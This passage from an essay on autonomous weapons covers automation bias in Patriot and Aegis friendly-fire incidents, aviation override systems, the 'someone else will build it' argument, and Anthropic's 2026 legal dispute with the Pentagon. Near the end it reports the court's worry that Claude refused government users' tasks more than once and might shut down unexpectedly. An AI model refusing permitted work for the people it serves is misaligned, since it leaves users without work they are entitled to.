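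Armed forces also make it harder to learn from failures. Anyone can read how the Qantas computers failed, but the board's full report on Patriot is classified.

Finally, an unnecessary pull-up delays a pilot by a few seconds, while a weapon's mistake can cause deaths that nobody can undo. Stopping a mistaken attack in progress also requires someone to notice the mistake. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The first crew ejected moments before a missile destroyed their jet, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. People had chosen those targets, but someone supervising an autonomous weapon could be just as slow to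 stop it.

### The Patriot crews who trusted the screen

Requiring a person to approve every attack doesn't help much if that person simply accepts the machine's output. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than it deserves and to stop checking its output.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed the supposed missile heading straight for them. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, got no answer, and fired, killing both airmen.

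The British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on missiles from around the world, not on those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

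Eleven days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre, the launchers were in automatic mode and fired when the crew made them ready, although nobody had ordered an attack. Unlike the people who approved the machine's mistake that killed the Tornado's crew, those involved may not have realised that they were approving anything.

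John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, investigated both cases. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the crews' trust to decisions made long before the war. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. It drilled them in routines instead of judgment, and often put inexperienced people in key positions. The general who asked for the study complained of an "absolute trust in automation".

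Patriot's error rate was low by some measures. It shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But American Patriot crews fired at only nine enemy missiles, so two of their eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare mistakes can make up a large share of the attacks. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm.

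The same bias can affect people who choose targets from lists. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* cites reports from Gaza that software that quickly generates targets encouraged people to rely too much on results nobody had verified. A person still approves each strike in such a system, so a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover it.

### Iran Air 655

The crew of the *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, made the opposite mistake. Their Aegis combat system had the correct altitude for the airliner, but several of them misread it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the confusion in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had less than five minutes to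 decide. An operator had picked up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which may have come from a different aircraft.

The computer added to the confusion by changing the airliner's track number and giving the old number to an American jet elsewhere, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. When the captain asked about the old number, someone told him that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. The commander of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had worked out that the contact was an airliner. He didn't say so because he assumed that the *Vincennes* and its Aegis radar had a better picture, which was also automation bias, although he wasn't using the system himself.

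The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that software might have done better, and it could certainly have read the altitude correctly. But Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft, and he doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the captain's decision. If the system had been set to fire by itself at anything that approached and ignored warnings, the passengers might have died anyway.

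People still make such mistakes with little involvement from machines. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December, and that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. These cases support Arkin's complaint about human judgment, but they don't show that a machine would have recognised the jets. Air Force Times reports that the crew of the *Gettysburg* wrongly believed that their identification system and data link were working. Software relying on the same equipment might have fired too.

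All this is a reason to require more of human control than a person's approval. A rule that required only approval would have allowed the attack on the Tornado. Patriot's operators needed more time, information from outside the system, and training in when to distrust it. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, along with better identification equipment and links between air-defence units.

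### Where missile defence fits

Automatic missile defence comes closest to meeting the conditions for a safe override. The people it protects want it to work, it attacks an object rather than a person, and each engagement lasts seconds. Crews can test it against target drones and switch it off. Watts told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that British forces have used air defences such as the Phalanx gun within set limits for decades.

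Patriot is also a missile defence, so the purpose of a weapon isn't enough to make it safe. What else is in the sky matters as well. If the software wrongly attacks a fraction *f* of friendly flights, *N* friendly aircraft fly, and it engages *M* missiles, the share of its attacks aimed at friends is

*fN* / (*fN* + *M*).

In 2003 *fN* was 2 and *M* was 9, which gives a share of 18%. At the same error rate, the share would have been about 0.05% with nine missiles and only 100 friendly flights, and about 0.2% with 900 missiles and the actual 41,000 friendly flights. Real error rates vary with the weather, the equipment and the enemy, but the calculation shows why automatic fire makes sense for a lone warship under attack and was a poor choice over Kuwait.

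The Defense Science Board accepted that crews would need Patriot's largely automatic design in a heavy missile attack. Always requiring a person's approval to fire could therefore get people killed. A better rule would limit automatic fire to periods and areas where few friendly or civilian aircraft are flying, and make a named officer responsible for turning it on. This resembles the second tier of the Red Cross's proposal.

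### A machine that can only refuse

A weapon could also override people by aborting an attack. Galliott and Scholz propose a missile that goes where people send it but calls off the strike if it unexpectedly detects a Red Cross emblem, a protected site or a signal of surrender. They call this "MinAI" (minimally just AI). It could never choose a target, and it would follow a short list of prohibitions rather than weigh civilian deaths against military value, as Arkin's ethical governor would.

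This design meets the conditions for a safe override much better than a drone that hunts people. Most governments already accept the laws it would enforce, and it can only abort attacks. If it aborts one by mistake, the army can usually attack again, but it can't undo a mistaken attack.

One objection is that fighters would paint red crosses on their ammunition stores to protect them. Galliott and Scholz reply that the missile would abort only for an *unexpected* emblem, so commanders who had already identified a fake could still order the strike. Misusing the emblem is illegal, and the missile would keep a log that investigators could check. They also want to publish the software and its training images so that researchers can find its weaknesses and poorer countries can use it. But publication would let an enemy take its time testing disguises, which may be a reason to share the code only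 with trusted testers.

A mistaken refusal can also kill people. If a missile turns away from a rocket launcher because of a painted sheet, the launcher's next rocket may hit a town. The aborted missile also has to come down somewhere. These dangers are serious, but commanders can reduce them by fitting the veto only to weapons used where they will probably be able to fire again.

The system would protect fewer people than its supporters hope, because most civilians don't wear an emblem. Galliott and Scholz think AI might prevent incidents such as the bombing of a bridge as a passenger train crosses it, as happened when NATO struck a bridge at Grdelica in Serbia in 1999. A missile that recognised only emblems, protected sites and surrender would have hit the train. Engineers could add trains to the list of things it recognises, but a longer list would lead to more mistakes and give an enemy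 more to imitate.

Automation bias could also return. An officer who knows that the missile will turn away from a hospital may spend less time checking whether the target is a hospital. The veto should therefore come after the usual human checks, without replacing any of them. An army could test whether the veto makes officers careless by giving two groups of officers the same simulated targets and telling only one group about the veto.

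### What the aviation argument refutes

Auto GCAS, TCAS and the veto-only missile are enough to refute a rule that no machine may ever override a person. The Überlingen collision also counts against the milder rule that a person's instruction must always take priority over a machine's.

The aviation record gives little support to weapons that search for people and attack them. Those weapons have unwilling targets and enemies who try to deceive them, and nobody can reverse their mistakes. They might still be more accurate than soldiers, but the evidence for that would have to come from tests of weapons, not from the rescue of thirteen pilots. Greater accuracy also wouldn't answer the argument from dignity.

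A government or company that wants to refuse such weapons can therefore drop the word "override" and forbid machines from starting an attack on people unless a person has decided to attack them. That rule would not affect any aircraft safety system.

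## Whether it matters morally that someone else will build it

Suppose a drone company offers an engineer a job writing software that lets its drones attack people without a human deciding to. She thinks such weapons are wrong, but if she turns the job down, the company will hire the next applicant and finish the drone on the same day. Her refusal would apparently change nothing, so she may as well take the salary. Companies reason the same way about competitors, and governments about rivals.

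The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that "someone else will do it anyway" in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover thought this was very hard for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, to refute. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan describes the same problem, that consequentialists seem to have no grounds for condemning an act that makes no difference to the outcome.

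The engineer could reply that refusing does change the outcome, or that the outcome isn't all that matters.

### George and the keener chemist

In a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that outcomes aren't all that matters morally. He imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would otherwise go to a chemist with no scruples, who would probably speed up the research.

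If only results count, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. Opposing these weapons is one of the commitments George has built his life around, and Williams found it absurd to expect him to drop it because of what another chemist would do. He argued that a person is specially responsible for what he does himself, and that any theory which leaves this out undermines his integrity.

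Glover suspected that people who reason like this care too much about their own moral purity. He discussed another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover could admire a visitor who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but he thought a visitor who decided that his integrity was worth nineteen lives would be putting his own virtue ahead of other people.

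George has a better case for refusing than the visitor does. No one is certain to die if George refuses, and the benefit of accepting depends on a guess about how much more slowly he would work than whoever took the job instead. Glover himself pointed out that a scientist who took such a job to do it badly would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and might find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

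### How refusing can change the outcome

Refusing a job can have good side effects even when someone else would take it. Glover's scientist could do useful research instead. His refusal might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover accepted that these effects are sometimes too small to matter. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by taking the job.

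But small effects can add up. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

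This argument answers people who say that their contribution is too small to matter, but not people who say that someone would replace them. Suppose a drone programme employs 200 engineers, who do 2,400 months of work a year. If forty candidates refuse jobs and each post stays empty for three months, the programme loses 120 months of work, or 5%. But if qualified people are waiting to take the jobs, it loses nothing, however many refuse. Refusals therefore slow a programme most when the work needs rare skills.

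Refusals can also encourage more refusals, an effect Glover called a spiral. A small party that wins some votes looks more worth voting for next time, and a currency loses value when people start selling it, so more people sell. Similarly, if a few respected engineers turn down weapons work, others may find it easier to do the same. Nobody can predict when such a spiral will start, and engineers who accept the work can also make others more willing to accept it.

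### An excuse for almost anything

A hired killer could say that his client would otherwise find another killer, and a torturer could say that the police would find another torturer. Glover thought that if we accept the weapons scientist's excuse, we could excuse almost any wrong in the same way. This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't show which step is mistaken.

A weapons maker might object that torture is wrong whoever does it, while a drone may defend a country. If that is true, the reason to build the drone is its value in defence, and it doesn't matter whether someone else would have built it.

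Governments also use "someone else will" differently from the engineer, usually to mean that refusing would put them at a disadvantage. If she refuses, another engineer builds the same drone for the same army. But China won't build America's drones if the United States refuses, so a refusal would leave the world with fewer autonomous weapons and might leave the United States weaker.

### Leaders who risk other people's lives

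George himself would suffer much of the harm from his refusal, though his family would suffer some of it too. A president who refuses a weapon on principle mostly risks the lives of soldiers and citizens, many of whom don't share the principle. They have trusted the president to protect them, and a president who avoids wrongdoing but whose country is conquered has failed them.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help. Glover notes that this question might lead a state in a nuclear standoff to conclude that it ought to disarm. If it then disarms alone, its enemy may destroy it.

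The most serious objection to unconditional refusal is that leaders have a duty to protect their citizens, but that duty doesn't permit everything that might protect them. A president may not torture an enemy general's children to learn his plans. Leaders often have other ways to defend their people too, as Nixon did when he gave up germ weapons but kept nuclear ones. The objection is strongest when a state has no good substitute for the weapon and may lose a war without it.

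### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that leaders may break a moral rule to save their country only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and of an exceptional kind, such as mass murder or enslavement, rather than ordinary military defeat.

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thought Britain could perhaps justify deliberately killing civilians while it fought the Nazis alone and had no other way to strike at Germany, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too. The bombing continued until 1945, and most of the civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed. Walzer also held that leaders who deliberately kill civilians in a real emergency are still guilty of a wrong.

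By this standard, the United States has no case for autonomous weapons that hunt people, because no enemy is close to conquering it. Ukraine has a much stronger case, but it would still have to show that these weapons could save it when other weapons could not. Drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen already provide much of the benefit.

Walzer's standard may be too strict here, because he designed it for the deliberate killing of civilians. The law of war already allows armies to kill enemy soldiers. If letting a machine choose which soldiers to kill wrongs them, that is probably a lesser wrong than bombing families in their homes, and a serious risk of losing a defensive war might be enough to justify it. Using a drone that can't tell soldiers from civilians would still have to meet the full standard.

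A government also can't wait for the emergency before it starts work, since the weapons take years to develop and test. Walzer faced a similar problem with nuclear deterrence. He thought it was wrong to threaten to destroy cities, but that states could be excused for doing so as long as they had no other protection and kept looking for an alternative. A state in Ukraine's position could develop autonomous weapons and keep them in reserve. The bombing of Germany suggests that it would find it hard to stop using them once it had started.

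### Google and Project Maven

Google has tested the claim that someone else will do the work. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find people and vehicles in drone video with AI, and Google supplied some of the software. The software helped human analysts and didn't fire weapons. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

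The employees' protest supports Glover's point about small contributions. One signature would have done nothing, but thousands changed the company's policy.

Later events support the people who expected someone else to do the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the project, and in 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. American forces used Maven that year to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google's largest rivals, Microsoft and Amazon, both said publicly in 2018 that they would keep working with the military. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to design AI for weapons, and by June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models for classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

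### Anthropic's two limits

The models the Pentagon wanted to replace were Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

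Anthropic said it refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare because Claude couldn't do it reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. Unlike George's objection, this one might not apply to a better model. But the company also said that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values, so reliability may not have been its only reason.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defense. The government normally uses this label for suppliers that might sabotage its systems for a foreign enemy.

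Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She struck down the label he had applied under one of the laws, along with the wider bans, but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The majority found it reasonable to exclude Anthropic over its refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the supply-chain risk label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

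Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the Pentagon had never reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the American commitment to use military AI lawfully (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 21 October 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

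### Do a supplier's limits override commanders?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made the point more carefully. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it shouldn't become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because voters can't hold the company to account.

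The Pentagon's best evidence is a court declaration by Emil Michael, its chief technology official, who said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. No commander could accept that in the middle of a battle. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage rules.

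Those rules were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, or change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. A commander would know the limits before an operation began, much as a pilot knows the limits of an aircraft.

It would be different if the model itself refused an order. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", and noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. In the one such case Judge Lin describes, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security work. The worry is still reasonable, because an army might want a missile that aborts its attack when it detects a Red Cross emblem, but it would want to choose and test that feature itself.

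Two of the appeal judges also stressed at a hearing in May how unpredictable these models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Such unpredictability is a reason for the Pentagon to be careful about depending on Claude, and equally a reason not to let Claude decide whom to kill. Government lawyers conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind.

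The accountability argument is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but not to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

### Who took Anthropic's place

OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI supplied the main replacements. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the project Google had left, had also come to use Claude but stopped using it months before that. Michael said Maven's users liked OpenAI's newer models better and found xAI's much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

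The new suppliers' terms are less clear. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so both companies presumably accepted one. When OpenAI announced its agreement, hours after the break with Anthropic, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He is a competitor, but he may be right. If the agreement only repeats the Pentagon's own policy, it doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows them.

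Anthropic's refusal therefore seems to have delayed the Pentagon's work by some months and done little else. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon could replace Claude that easily, the refusal didn't endanger American troops, and Hegseth was wrong to claim that it put Silicon Valley ideology above their lives. But he had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. If Claude was that important, refusing was riskier for the troops, but it also did more to hold back the use Anthropic objected to.

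The dispute may matter more for its effect on other companies. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. This is the kind of influence on colleagues that Glover had in mind. But Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the next company that considers refusing can expect a much larger penalty than the contract Google lost when it left Maven in 2018.
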